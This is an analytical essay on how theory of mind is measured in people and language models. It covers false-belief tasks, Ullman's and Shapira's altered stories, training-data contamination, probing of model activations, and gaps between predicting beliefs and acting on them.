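In *Theory of Mind*, Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, compares theory of mind to a toolbox and arranges the tools from simple to complex. The simplest are telling agents from objects and recognising goals. Imitation and automatic empathy come next, followed by joint attention and seeing things from another person's position. The most complex tools include simulating other people's thoughts and inferring them explicitly. A tester would measure how many of the tools a system has and whether it chooses the right one. One tool, assuming that other people know what we know, often works but can mislead us. If you know that Brianna dislikes Fred's new curtains and hear her tell him that they are beautiful, you will probably overestimate how easily Fred can tell that she is being sarcastic. A tester could look for the same mistake in a model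 by telling it something that Fred doesn't know.

Malle's explicit inference uses general knowledge, knowledge of the particular person, facial expressions, behaviour and what the person has seen. These include all three of Byom and Mutlu's kinds of evidence. If Malle is right, a system that is poor at explicit inference could do badly on all three components for the same reason.

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for keeping track of beliefs. One is fast but limited, and the other is slow but flexible. The fast system can register where someone last came across an object, but not how that person thinks of it. Suppose Ana doesn't know that her neighbour is also her favourite novelist, and she sees the novelist enter a library. She would still expect to find her neighbour at home. The fast system can't represent this expectation, because it doesn't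 distinguish between two ways of thinking about the same man. A tester would time people's answers and look for mistakes in cases like this. A language model's response time can't be interpreted in the same way, so only the pattern of mistakes would be useful for testing one. Bohl and van den Bos argue that fast and slow processes usually work together in real encounters and affect each other. If so, separate scores for the two would leave out this interaction.

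In 2015, Sara Schaafsma and colleagues argued that the concept of theory of mind is too vague to study as it stands. They proposed breaking it down into basic processes, linking these to particular tasks and to the brain, and rebuilding the concept from the results. For the Sally–Anne task, the processes might include noticing what Sally saw, remembering where she left the ball, and setting aside one's own knowledge of where it is now. A tester would vary the demand on one process while keeping the others the same, much as Zaitchik did when she replaced Sally's belief with a photograph. Testing this way takes more work than testing each component, but a low score would be easier to explain.

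### Which tasks require theory of mind?

These divisions all rest on the assumption that the tests measure some part of theory of mind. Quesque and Rossetti (2020) examined the classic tests in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* and concluded that most don't require participants to represent another person's mental state, and that some don't require them to represent any mental state.

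They proposed two criteria, which Montgomery and colleagues summarise. The participant must have to represent what another person thinks, and must have to do so even when it conflicts with someone else's view or with the facts. Here they are applied to one task from each component:

| Component and task | Must the participant represent another's mental state? | Do perspectives conflict? |
|---|---|---|
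| Shared world knowledge: Helen's white lie about the encyclopedias | Yes, what Helen wants her parents to think | Yes, her parents will believe she is pleased and the reader knows she isn't |
| Social cues: the eyes test | No, matching an expression with a word can be enough | No |
| Interpretation of actions: Maxi's chocolate | Yes, where Maxi thinks it is | Yes, the child knows it has moved |

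Quesque and Rossetti accept the Strange Stories and false-belief tasks but reject the eyes test. The case for the Strange Stories is weaker than it appears in the table, because a participant could explain Helen's remark using the rule that people say nice things about presents. Quesque and Rossetti also reject the animations, because people may read intentions directly from the way the shapes move. The students' scores count slightly against this, since scores on the animations grouped with those on the two tests they accept and not with those on the eyes test.

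By these criteria, a system could get a perfect score for social cues without having shown any theory of mind. Byom and Mutlu could agree, since they describe sources of evidence about minds. Someone who can't read a face lacks some of the evidence but may reason well about the rest. In that case, it would be a mistake to average the three scores or to treat the social cues score as a third of a system's theory of mind.

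### How cues combine

Even if the components are separate, people seldom use them one at a time. Byom and Mutlu point out that emotional displays in daily life rarely appear without other cues, and that another person's words, face, voice and actions often give the same information. Tests of isolated cues may therefore underestimate people's theory of mind.

Bayes' rule shows how an observer could combine two cues. Suppose Ben sees the woman with the hideous jumper glance away as she says, "It's lovely." If speakers are three times as likely to look away when they are being sarcastic as when they are sincere, Ben should multiply the odds of sarcasm by three.

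If he knows nothing about the family, he might start with a 20% chance of sarcasm, or odds of 1 to 4. The glance raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. If he knows that she had begged her husband not to buy another jumper, he might start at 70%, or 7 to 3. The same glance raises those odds to 7 to 1, or 88%.

Seeing her eyes doesn't change Ben's best guess in either case, which is "sincere" in the first and "sarcastic" in the second. With these numbers, the glance can change a yes-or-no answer only if the context has put the chance of sarcasm between 25% and 50%. On a test with only clear-cut situations, a system that used the glance would get the same score as one that ignored it. To tell them apart, a tester has to use ambiguous situations or ask for probabilities.

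### When one cue changes another

Multiplying by three works only if the glance is three times as likely when the woman is sarcastic as when she is sincere, whatever else is happening. If a waiter drops a tray as she speaks, she will probably look round either way, so the glance is not evidence and the probability of sarcasm stays at 20%. If her family jokes by staring straight at the victim, looking away makes sarcasm less likely. If she looks away three times as often when she is sincere, the probability falls from 20% to about 8%.

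Cues can also overlap. Suppose she also draws out the word "lovely", which is three times as likely if she is being sarcastic. If the two cues are independent once we know whether she is sarcastic, Ben can multiply the odds of sarcasm by nine, which raises the probability from 20% to 69%. But if she always looks away when she draws out a word, he learns nothing new from the glance, and the probability should rise only to 43%. He would then be far too confident if he treated the cues as independent.

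Sometimes the context changes how the cue itself looks. In the study of tennis players, people judged the same face as positive on one body and negative on another, so no fixed value for the face could account for both judgments. A system might therefore know what a glance, a drawl and a grimace usually mean, and know the family's history, but still misread the woman because it doesn't know how the cues and the history affect one another. Testing each component separately wouldn't detect this problem.

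### Combining faces and outcomes

Desmond Ong, Jamil Zaki and Noah Goodman studied how people combine such evidence in 2015. Their participants saw characters spin a wheel to win money, and judged how the characters felt. Some saw only how much a character won, some saw only the face, and others saw both. The researchers then tried to predict the judgements of people who saw both from the judgements of those who saw one:

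P(emotion | face, outcome) ∝ P(emotion | face) × P(emotion | outcome) ÷ P(emotion)

The division is needed because the first two terms both already account for how common the emotion is, which would otherwise count twice. Suppose half of all players are happy, a faint smile alone would make happiness 60% likely, and a good prize alone would make it 80% likely. Those are odds of 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1, which multiply to 6 to 1, so the smile and the prize together make happiness 86% likely. This rule predicted people's judgements better than either cue alone did.

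The rule assumes that the prize affects the face only through the emotion. That is reasonable for someone spinning a prize wheel alone, but less reasonable for a runner-up smiling at the winner in front of an audience. She smiles because the situation calls for it, whatever she feels, and an observer has to know that losers are expected to smile to interpret her face correctly. The experiment is good evidence that people can combine a face and an outcome sensibly, but it doesn't cover cases in which one changes the meaning of the other.

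In 2024, Kanishk Gandhi, with Ong, Goodman and others, compared GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 567 people on 1,280 scenarios involving outcomes, expressions, emotions and how the characters saw their situation. The models agreed with people's judgements at least as well as people agreed with one another, and sometimes predicted the most common answer better than the average person did. Reasoning step by step helped all three. However, agreement with the most common answer doesn't show how a model weighed the evidence. If the outcome alone indicates the right emotion in most scenarios, a model can agree with people while hardly using the expression.

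Later studies that varied the evidence found more problems, such as GPT-4o's difficulty with hand gestures and Qwen3-Omni's false alarms about sarcasm. Each model had the separate pieces of evidence but combined them badly, so a profile that credited it for each piece would have been misleading.

A tester can directly measure how a model combines context with a glance by asking it for probabilities with the context alone and then with the glance added. If the glance moves the model from 20% to 43% in one family, it should move the model from 70% to about 88% in another where the glance is equally strong evidence. A model that added 23 percentage points would give 93%, and one that ignored the context would give 43% both times. The tester could then change the story so that the waiter drops his tray, and check whether the model stops using the glance as evidence.

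## Whether a passing score means the same in a model

When a four-year-old says that Maxi will look for his chocolate in the cupboard, psychologists assume that she worked this out from what Maxi saw and what he missed. They therefore expect her to answer correctly about Sally's ball too, and about most other stories in which someone leaves the room and misses a change. A language model can give the same answer, but if it used a different method, the answer is much weaker evidence of how it will do on similar stories.

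Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about models to two ideas of what it means to have theory of mind. Under the first, a model has it if it matches people's behaviour, meaning that it attributes the same mental states as people do when it reads the same story. The second also requires the model to match people's computation, the steps that take them from the story to the answer. They give the example of a robot that raises its arm whenever it detects a red dot, which matches an animal's behaviour in the mirror test but not its computation. The robot's success shows neither that it recognises itself nor that the test is useless for animals.

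For example, a system could answer 7 × 8 by multiplying or by looking up the answer in a stored table. Both methods work for every question in the table, but only multiplying works for 213 × 261, which isn't in it. The method matters because it determines how the system will do on questions that nobody has tried.

Hu and colleagues want tests to examine the computation a model uses to reach its answers. This is hard because researchers still disagree about what people compute. A model that ran inverse planning would match people if Baker and colleagues are right about how people reason, but perhaps not if people mostly rely on quick rules.

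### Popcorn and chocolate

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 performed about as well as nine-year-olds on false-belief stories, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of their training. He argued that either the models had theory of mind or the standard tests didn't measure it, even in children.

One of his stories is about a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that she believes the bag is full of chocolate. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability that when John returns, he thinks the cat is in the basket.

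Later that month, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed these two stories so that the character no longer had a reason to hold the false belief. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 still assigned to the old answer. The first question about each story was what the character believes. The second question was what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted with the bag, in one story, and where the man will look for the cat in the other.

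| Change to the story | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes her | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% | 74% |
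| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 got one answer right in the transparent-bag story, giving popcorn a higher probability than chocolate as the food Sam loved. Ullman had at first reported a mistake here too, but later found that an extra space in his prompt had changed the answer to chocolate. This supports his view that the model's answers depended on trivial details, but it also shows the risk of relying on a few handmade stories.

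*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) records Kosinski's reply that Ullman picked only two of his 40 tasks. This would be a good objection to an estimate of how often the model fails, but Ullman was arguing that some failures count for more than an average suggests. For example, if a machine gets 100 products from the times tables right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we shouldn't conclude that it has 99% mastered multiplication.

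Ullman also rejected the dilemma. People judge minds partly by what they know of the process behind the behaviour. For example, they don't feel obliged to answer a message wishing them a nice day if they know it is recorded. A researcher can therefore accept the false-belief task for children, who have heard far less language than a model has read, and still doubt that a model passing it has theory of mind.

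### A wider test

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, made the comparison more systematic. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's posture. They wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's stories, along the lines Ullman had suggested, and tested several generations of OpenAI's models. These are some results for the stories about moved objects, averaged over two questions about the character's belief:

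| Version of the story | davinci-002 (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 94% | 69% |
| The object is on the containers instead of in them | 71% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 67% | 0% |

GPT-4 got 97.5% on the original stories and 83% when someone told the character about the move. It was excellent at the standard test but worse than its predecessor at these three variations. Better belief tracking alone should have raised both sets of scores. GPT-4 seems instead to have become better at recognising the format of a false-belief story, even in stories that contain no false belief. The figures are rough because the 73 items of this type are split among five versions, averaging about fifteen each.

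Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. People seldom write down what is obvious, and a story about a character who is right about where the cat is would be dull, so a model trained on human writing may expect a surprising turn. Developers also train models to be helpful, which may lead the models to assume that a detail such as the label must matter. But Shapira and colleagues go too far when they say that a model that fails even one task lacks theory of mind in general. Adults make the error of reaching for the hidden candle in Keysar's director task, and nobody concludes from this that they lack theory of mind.

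Kosinski published a revised study in 2024 that addressed part of the criticism. Each of the 40 tasks now combined a false-belief story with three in which the character knew the truth, plus reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass a task. The GPT-3.5 model that had done as well as nine-year-olds now passed 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-olds.

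A model that assumed every character was mistaken would have scored zero, and one that guessed between two answers each time would have passed about one task in 256. These simple strategies therefore can't explain GPT-4's 75%. But GPT-4 could score 75% and still fail on tasks with transparent containers. Hu and colleagues point out that the evidence for theory of mind in models mostly concerns whether they match human behaviour, while the evidence against it comes from altered stories meant to expose a computation different from the human one. A model can match human behaviour without using the same computation.

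### Which step was missing?

A model that fails the transparent-bag task may be unable to track beliefs, or it may not infer that people can see through transparent plastic. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out which by spelling out one step of the reasoning at a time.

In one story from Pi and colleagues, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted. The question for the model is whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The right answer is ice cream, since she can see it. They used 14 such stories and ran each version 20 times. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

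| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| The container is transparent and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container before reading the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 37% | 40% |
| She then looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
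| She then looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She then looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

*Understanding Large Language Models* takes the study as evidence that the models lacked knowledge of the physical world, but the results don't fit this well. Telling the models that anyone could see inside the container made no difference, so ignorance of what "transparent" means can't be the main problem. Telling them that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, but GPT-4 did well only when the story said that she recognised the contents.

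That sentence is about Anna's mind and nearly states what she believes. GPT-4 could combine it with her delight to infer what she likes, but it hadn't inferred from her looking at the ice cream that she knew it was there. Pi and colleagues say this inference is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. They also think the results count against pure pattern matching, because adding the helpful sentence didn't make the stories more like the standard test. Part of the improvement may have come from mentioning any mental state, since "visualises" also helped. GPT-3.5 barely beat chance even with the most helpful sentence, so it was probably missing other steps.

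This makes it hard to assign a failure to one component. We would expect a system to answer "jam" if it didn't know what transparent containers are like, which is world knowledge, or didn't assume that people look at what they are reading, which concerns gaze. We would expect the same answer if it got both of these right but failed to connect seeing with knowing. Byom and Mutlu's scheme puts false-belief tasks under the interpretation of actions, so a developer might take GPT-4's 20% as a sign that it interprets actions badly, when any of these failures could be the cause. Because they all produce the same wrong answer, only changes to the story, like those Pi and colleagues made, can show which step failed.

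### Are the altered stories fair?

Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, raise a further objection to altered stories. As models improve, testers have to write trickier items. These demand more memory, vocabulary and physical reasoning, so a model may fail for reasons that have little to do with understanding other minds. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), James Strachan and colleagues gave some altered stories to people, who also did worse on them than on the originals, though still better than the models.

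A story's wording can also mislead. In one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", it is labeled "video files". A new engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" suggests that somebody will be confused, but the correct answer is that nobody is.

Some of Ullman's own items have this problem. His question about Mark seems the simplest of the eight, because Mark moved the cat himself and so knows where he put it. But the story adds that John and Mark "don't know what happened in the room when they were away". This is true, since nothing happened after Mark left, but it suggests that he missed something.

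This objection weakens the case that models can't reason about beliefs, but it doesn't restore confidence in the original scores. People understand most of these stories despite the distractions, and a model that can't is less useful in ordinary conversation, which is full of irrelevant remarks. The best remedy is to give people the same items and add control questions, such as whether Anna can see what is in the container. A model that gets the control question right but still answers "jam" has failed at something closer to theory of mind.

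### Tests in the training data

A model may also pass because its training data included the test. The Sally–Anne story appears in textbooks, articles and many web pages, often with the answer. Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 scored at or above the human level on several established tests, and critics replied that it had probably been trained on the items.

Kosinski tried to prevent this by having a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write new stories. Other researchers wrote a new set of tests, ToMBench, on which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people, according to *Understanding Large Language Models*. GPT-4 clearly hadn't just memorised the answers to particular items. But new stories can follow an old pattern closely. Shapira and colleagues set Kosinski's story about a bottle of beer with a "wine" label next to the one about the hard drive,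 and the two match almost phrase by phrase. A model could learn the pattern from one and apply it to the other.

Publishing the items creates another problem, because companies can keep updating their models after release and may train them on the examples researchers used to show a weakness. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and compare it to adding each missed answer to a stored multiplication table, which raises the score without changing the method. Ullman foresaw this in 2023 and declined to supply a systematic set of variations. He added in a footnote that his paper was probably already making things harder for future researchers.

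A correct answer to the popcorn bag item from a 2026 model is therefore weak evidence that it reasons better than GPT-3.5. New items help only until someone sends them to a model that its developer keeps updating. Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that no longer change. This makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out the strongest models, which are mostly closed.

An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story in which Alice puts her violin in a blue container and her sister moves it to a red one while she is out. The story has four containers, and the researchers asked several models to predict how people would divide their answers between them. GPT-5 predicted that 80% to 85% would favour the blue container, but the true figure was 59% to 71%. Between 46% and 62% of its written reasoning cited research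 findings, such as the finding that most people choose the original container. Those studies typically used two containers, so GPT-5 had applied a familiar result to a situation it didn't fit.

It was reasonable for GPT-5 to cite research, since the question was about what participants do. But if a model can recognise a false-belief experiment, a correct answer may come from descriptions of such experiments in its training data instead of from reasoning about Alice.

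### Later models

The failures of 2023 are a poor guide to current models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) gave newly written versions of Ullman's alterations to models that reason step by step before answering. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box that is labeled "nike shoes" but has toys inside. Reasoning made the models more robust to such alterations. This is better evidence of progress than success with the original popcorn bag story, but the new stories keep Ullman's types of change, so a model trained on those types might also do well on them.

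*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) used a different test, in which models had to plan actions that would give someone else a particular belief. Scores varied widely between models. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 55% for people, 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Does GPT-4o have a theory?

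Altered stories test the computation indirectly, by looking for cases where a wrong method gives a wrong answer. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested it more directly in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They take "theory" literally, as a single model of how mental states cause behaviour. Such a theory should combine beliefs, desires and costs sensibly (coherence), work the same way in different settings (abstractness), and give explanations that agree with its predictions (consistency). Only the coherence test compares GPT-4o with a human standard, so a system with a theory unlike the human one could still pass the other two.

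In their first study, Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict which of two containers a character named Jason would open. He stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside either, but he has a belief about what each contains, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The study tested all 243 combinations of his beliefs, his desires and the actual contents. GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a set of rules for rational action than with simpler rules that ignored his beliefs, his desires or the walk to the basket. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o may have a coherent theory of mind.

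The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect from 243 cases. The real contents shouldn't affect Jason's choice, which leaves 27 combinations of belief and desire. He should cross the room only if he thinks the box contains only a fruit he dislikes and the basket contains something better, which is true of four combinations. In the other 23, or 85%, the right answer is the box, which is nearer. GPT-4o did better than a rule that always chose the box, so it must have got some of the four right, but most of the evidence comes from those four combinations.

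The second study set the same problem at a film festival. Two films, each two hours long, start in 5 and 90 minutes, and the character has beliefs about their genres. The early film corresponds to the box and the late one to the basket. If GPT-4o used one abstract theory, its answers in one setting should closely predict its answers in the other. Muchovej and colleagues also reversed the problem by giving GPT-4o the character's choice and asking for the missing beliefs or desires.

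| What GPT-4o had to infer | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 |
| Desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

Only GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs carried over well between the settings. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that it has no abstract theory of mind. But they assume that walking 50 steps is as burdensome as waiting 85 minutes. People, too, might be more willing to cross a room for an orange than to wait that long for a romance. The study had no human group, so it can't show how much of the difference between the settings is specific to GPT-4o.

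The third study avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o's answers within each setting. Suppose that Jason walks to the basket, and GPT-4o infers that he likes apples and thinks the box is full of them. Given those mental states, it should predict that he will open the box, so they don't explain why he walked to the basket. Muchovej and colleagues checked for such conflicts by giving GPT-4o its own inferences and seeing whether it predicted the original action. In a stricter check, they applied Bayes' rule to its action predictions and compared the results with the mental states it inferred directly. GPT-4o fell well short on both checks in both settings.

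This is the strongest of the three results, and it agrees with BigToM, where GPT-4 was far better at inferring people's beliefs from what they saw than from what they did. A system whose predictions and explanations don't match can't be using a single model of the mind both to predict actions and to explain them.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the study or repeated its three tests on a later model. It used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so it is poor evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to perform similarly, because models often fail to learn the causal structure behind their data, though they accept that larger models might develop a theory. Their prediction would be easy to check, because the method works with any model that reports probabilities for its answers.

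### Beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also look for beliefs inside a model. As a model processes a story, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact about the story from them. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe how Zhu, Zhang and Wang did this in 2024 with two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The probes could predict both where an object really was and where the character thought it was. In Maxi's case, the activations would represent both where the chocolate is, in the green cupboard, and where Maxi thinks it is, in the blue cupboard.

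A probe might pick up information that the model never uses. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues shifted the models' activations along the direction that the probes had identified. The models' scores on theory-of-mind questions changed, even on kinds of question that the probes hadn't been trained on, so the models were probably using a record of the character's belief to answer.

A test score alone can't show whether a model keeps a character's belief separate from the facts. Internal evidence that models do this counts against the idea that they just repeat the usual ending of a familiar story, which wouldn't require that separation. Internal evidence also helps to explain failures. Bortoletto and colleagues found that models' record of the real situation stayed fairly stable when they reworded the prompt, while the record of someone else's belief shifted even with changes that shouldn't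 matter. The record of belief was more reliable in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. Some of the fragility in test scores therefore seems to begin in how models represent beliefs, before they choose an answer.

None of this shows that a model works out a character's belief the way people do. Children learn about minds partly through joint attention, pretend play and conversations about what others want, whereas models learn almost entirely from text and need far more of it. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that stories are an important part of that text. "Little Red Riding Hood", for example, depends on the girl not knowing that a wolf has taken her grandmother's place. A system that learned from such plots might well expect false beliefs in any situation that resembles them, as GPT-4 did with the transparent containers.

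Researchers who look inside a model for theory of mind still have to define it, so that they know what to look for. Hu and colleagues suggest using theories such as inverse planning as a guide, because they specify variables (beliefs, desires and goals) that a model should represent. A researcher could then change the desire the model represents, leave the belief alone, and check whether the action the model predicts changes as the theory requires.

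### Validating a human test for a machine

Psychologists validated their tests on people. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, argues that this validation doesn't carry over to models. Validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, and that interpretation may not hold when a different kind of system takes the test. Researchers would have to show again that the items cover the ability, that the answers come from the right kind of process, that answers to related items correlate, that scores relate to other measures as they should, and that using the scores has acceptable consequences.

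The faux pas results in Strachan and colleagues' 2024 comparison show how a score can mislead. In a faux pas story, someone says something hurtful without realising it, and the participant has to say whether the speaker knew. Llama 2-70B did poorly on most of the other tests but beat both GPT-4 and people on this one. It had a strong tendency to answer that characters didn't know things, and it failed to adjust when the researchers added stories in which the speaker probably did know. GPT-4 had the opposite problem. It gave noncommittal answers when asked whether the speaker knew, but answered correctly when asked which was more likely.

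So on the original test, the model that was worse at working out what people knew got the higher score. People are unlikely to score well on the faux pas test through such a rigid habit, so its designers had little reason to guard against it. A validation study with models would first have to look for such habits.

Validation would not require models to behave just like people. Adults' scores on different theory-of-mind tests hardly correlate with each other, so it would be unfair to demand high correlations from a model. Lin recommends defining versions of psychological concepts for computers that keep each concept's role in explaining behaviour without assuming a human mechanism. For theory of mind, that role might be to predict what people will do from what they have seen and what they want, in situations unlike those in the training data.

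### When matching behaviour is enough

Lin also argues that the evidence required should depend on the claim. A company that uses a model to sort complaints by what customers want needs to know that the model sorts them accurately and that small changes in wording don't affect the result, but it doesn't need to know how the model does it. A researcher who uses a model to stand in for human participants must also show that its answers vary as people's do, and one who uses it to explain human thought must show that its processes are like those of people.

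*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) proposes studying how people and AI systems work together instead of asking whether a model has theory of mind. It cites an experiment in which giving an AI agent theory-of-mind abilities did not significantly change how well its team performed. Its other argument, that models only reproduce statistical patterns from human text, is weaker, because a system might have to learn a good deal about minds to predict what people write. *Understanding Large Language Models* argues similarly that a simple training objective doesn't limit a system to simple abilities.

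The case for judging by behaviour is convincing for most everyday uses. People rarely know how their friends work out what others think, and they trust the friends who are usually right. But they have seen those friends in many situations, and can assume that their friends' minds work much like their own. They may not have seen a model in as many situations, and may not be able to assume that it works as they do. Muchovej and colleagues care about the computation because a system with a general theory of how minds work should make sensible judgements even in unfamiliar situations.

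Matching behaviour is therefore enough when the test resembles how the system will be used, as it can with customer complaints. A profile of component scores is meant to predict how a system will deal with people in general from a few dozen stories or pictures, but GPT-4 could score 97.5% on one set of stories and zero on a slightly different one. Anyone reading ChatGPT's uneven scores on the Strange Stories and the false-belief tasks as strengths and weaknesses would first need to know whether the same pattern appears when the stories change.

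## From naming a belief to acting on it

A child who hears about Maxi has no part in his story. He won't react to her answer, and she can think about it as long as she likes. Byom and Mutlu criticize such spectator tasks for this, as do Leonhard Schilbach and colleagues, who argue that people have different motives, and use partly different brain processes, when they engage with someone than when they only watch.

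Some evidence supports this. People tend to look at the eyes of others in drawings, photographs and films, but Evan Risko and colleagues found that how much people look at someone's eyes changes when that person might interact with them. The brain also responds more strongly to a direct gaze in person. These findings show that people respond differently to a live partner, but not that they understand the partner any better or worse.

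Someone taking part in an encounter also has to act on what she works out. A reader of the Strange Stories only has to explain why Helen praised the encyclopedias, but Helen's parents would also have to decide whether to offer to exchange them. The fourth premise of the argument for component scores, that success on the tests carries over to interaction, assumes that a system that can explain Helen's praise can also decide how to respond to it.

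### Saying, predicting and doing

Explicit theory of mind is saying what someone believes, and applied theory of mind is using that belief to predict or choose an action. Suppose Ben knows that a meeting has moved from room 4 to room 6, and that Ana hasn't heard. He shows explicit theory of mind if, when asked, he says Ana thinks the meeting is in room 4. He shows applied theory of mind if he expects her to go to room 4, or sends her a message about the change. If he answered the question correctly but then sat in room 6 wondering where she was, he would have the explicit kind without the applied kind. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) cites clinical research in which some people show this pattern.

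*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) divides theory of mind differently. "Literal" theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, and also covers naming their mental states. "Functional" theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner.

| What Ben does | Explicit or applied | Literal or functional |
|---|---|---|
| Says that Ana thinks the meeting is in room 4 | Explicit | Literal |
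| Predicts that she will go to room 4 | Applied | Literal |
| Sends her a message | Applied | Functional |

Riemer and colleagues argue that psychologists can usually rely on literal tests, because a person who can predict what others will do normally uses that prediction when deciding what to do. They think no one should assume that a language model does the same.

### A partner who always plays Rock

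They began with Rock, Paper, Scissors. Each model played 100 rounds against a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner that always plays Rock, the best strategy is to always play Paper, which earns 1 point per round, while choosing at random earns 0 on average. The researchers measured how far each player fell short of the best possible score, and separately asked the models to predict the partner's next move.

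| Player | Correct predictions | Shortfall per round | Shortfall if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that tallies past moves and results | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 almost always predicted its partner's next move correctly but played about as badly as random choice would. Random play is the safest strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but it makes little sense against one who has played Rock fifty times in a row. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, played almost perfectly but was much worse at predicting its partner's moves. Its shortfall rose to 0.91 when the partner's moves depended on earlier rounds instead.

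These results show that a model can predict its partner's moves well but play badly, or the reverse. They are weaker evidence about theory of mind, because a program that tallies moves did well at both without representing anyone's beliefs. Even when given the partner's actual next move, Llama 3 70B fell short by 0.24 points per round. The shortfall dropped to 0.15 when the instructions stressed getting the highest score, and to 0.10 when the researchers also removed the list of payoffs. A player who already knows the partner's next move doesn't need to infer what the partner is thinking, so the remaining errors must have another cause. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble reasoning over a long record of past rounds.

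### Mouldy crisps

A test with very short stories avoids that difficulty. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, collected 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
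3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

The first question tests explicit theory of mind and the other two test applied theory of mind. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to realise for itself that nobody can see into a closed can. Language models wrote the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human judges all approved. These are some of the results, where guessing would give 50%:

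| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 nearly always answered that the character didn't know about the problem, but over a third of the time it predicted that she would act as if she did. People's answers to the three questions are more consistent.

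GPT-4o's reasoning about another story shows how the mistake can happen. Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control instead of offering to help. When asked to think step by step, it reasoned that the neighbour would be worried about the snake, and gave the same wrong answer.

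The scores on the third question are harder to interpret because "Was that reasonable?" can mean "reasonable given what Mary knew" or "a good idea given the facts". Buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea, so a model that took the question in the latter sense would score far below 50% without having misunderstood Mary. The second question doesn't have this ambiguity, so it gives better evidence of a gap.

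The first question may also be too easy. In every story the character is unaware of the problem, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters scored 91.8% on this question, while the version with three billion scored only 62.1%, which suggests that a tendency to answer "no" helped at least one small model. Adding stories in which Mary opens the can and looks inside would show which models answer "no" regardless of the story.

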